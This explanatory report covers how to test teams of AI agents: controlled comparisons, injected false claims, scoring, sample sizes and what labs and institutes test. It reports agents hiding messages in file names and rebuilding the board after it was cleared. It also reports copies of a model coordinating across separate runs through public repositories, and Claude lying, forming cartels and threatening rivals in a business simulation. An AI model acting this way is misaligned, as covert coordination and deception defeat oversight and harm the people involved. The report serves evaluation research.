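A comparison of connected and separate agents should account for differences in how much computation they use and what they search. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that worked separately. With Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws and the separate ones found 21. But the connected agents used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents, and about half of the flaws they found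 were outside the code the separate agents were told to search. Within the same code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

#### Checking that separate agents are separate

Capable agents may communicate with each other even when the experimenter doesn't intend them to. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, used file names in a compromised software store as a hidden message board while they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared the board without realising it was there, and the agents later set it up again. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs.

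Agents could reach one another through shared files, accounts and websites, so a "no contact" run is worth little unless someone checks these channels.

The OpenAI incident also shows why the comparison is needed, because without a run in which similar agents had no board, nobody can tell how much the messages contributed to the attack. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing it, which looks like spread. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cyber tasks.

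#### Changing one thing at a time

If the company also wants to compare a star with a chain, it should keep the model, roles, tools, memory and number of messages the same. Tian and colleagues changed the whole framework along with the number of agents. When Huang and colleagues changed the structure, they also changed the amount of spare capacity, and when Yu and colleagues changed it, they also changed the attacker's position.

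Varying one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In the coding tests with GPT-4o, shared memory was associated with more harm in a star and less in a mesh, although neither change was certain. A company that plans to use a mesh with shared memory has to test that combination.

The false claim should also start with each of the six agents in turn. An overall rate of 22% could mean that the claim causes an unsafe order in 72% of runs when the coordinator receives it and in 12% when any other agent does:

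(72 + 5 × 12) / 6 = 22

The average is the right figure if an attacker is equally likely to reach any agent, but a company should plan for the 72% if the attacker can choose which agent to target. Testing each position in each of three structures 200 times takes 3,600 runs, so a company may need a smaller first round to decide which conditions to test 200 times.

#### Scoring beliefs, actions and ordinary work

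At the end of a run, the tester can copy each honest agent and privately ask the copy whether the product is safe, so that the question doesn't influence the team. The tester separately records whether the buyer placed an order, because *Colosseum* found that false beliefs and bad decisions don't rise together.

If four agents accept the claim but the checker blocks the order, the checker has succeeded, but the false beliefs are still a warning. An unsafe order from a team in which every agent rejects the claim would suggest a fault in how the team turns its information into a decision.

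The test must also include ordinary orders, some of them for products that really have passed their safety tests. Otherwise, a team that refuses every order would get a perfect safety score. Similarly, the lone dissenter must sometimes be telling the truth, because a test in which the dissenter always lies rewards a team for ignoring dissent.

Anthropic tested both sides of this problem. In one experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the other, groups of four chose between two options. Facts known to all members supported the wrong option, while facts that individual members alone held supported the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the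 other models.

A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents were capable of the task. The groups failed, even with no liar among them, because members did not share what they knew or did not insist on it once the others agreed with each other. Making agents more sceptical might help in the first experiment and hurt in the second.

#### How many runs are enough?

If runs D and E are each repeated n₀ and n₁ times on separate cases, an approximate 95% interval for the effect of contact is

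(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

With 200 runs of each, the hypothetical 18-point effect has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true effect is probably between 12 and 24. With 20 runs of each, the margin would be about 20 points, which is too wide to establish that contact did any harm.

The formula treats every run as independent. Ten runs of the same case tell the tester less than one run of ten different cases. The same is true of agents in one conversation, who influence each other by design. For answers that come in groups of m, the effective number of answers is roughly

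n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. If 200 runs each produce five honest agents' answers and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 333 independent ones.

More runs won't correct for an unrepresentative set of cases. If testers search for scenarios in which agents fail, the failure rate in those scenarios is a poor guide to how often agents fail in normal use. Anthropic makes this point about its own audits, and adds that differences between models may partly reflect how hard testers searched for failures in each one. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The company using the agents could reduce both problems by drawing test cases from its real orders.

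### What do laboratories and public institutes test?

According to Anderson, writing in August 2026, the only test of several agents in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models was Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of group capability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

The summary of Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 lists tests of malicious use of agents for coding and operating computers, agents' ability to run influence campaigns, and their resistance to prompt injection. The summary for Mythos 5.1, from September, lists the same areas. But a test of whether one agent obeys an injected command doesn't measure how far the command spreads or what the team does with it.

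Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, revealed behaviour that a test of a single agent might have missed. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds there. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks, and it disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. The training against exploitation might have looked successful in a test of whether one agent could resist a dishonest partner.

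Anthropic's experiments with incompatible goals, lying scouts and divided information go much further than its system cards. Anthropic reports the number of runs for several of the tests, and the divided-information test includes a single-agent baseline. But all the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic expects real-world groups to be more varied.

Public institutes have so far published more about incidents and governance than about measured rates of spread. The UK AI Security Institute reported coordination between copies of Mythos 5, but this came from cybersecurity tests, not a planned study of groups. Reid and colleagues sort systems by who controls the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or nobody in particular, as on the open internet. They also say that many of the controls they recommend depend on evaluating multi-agent systems, which they identify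 as a gap.

The companies consulted seldom connected agents by design. When a customer-service system did use several, often only one was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception, since a main agent may start others to work on parts of a task in parallel. Agents belonging to different people could also interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase, and no one may have thought to test them as a group.

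The test described above assumes that one organisation controls every agent. A company that buys through another firm's agent can't replace that agent's messages, question a copy of it or move the false claim to that agent's position. Research offers little guidance on this case, since 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited used a fixed set of agents. The other two let agents create new ones, but under a single administrator.
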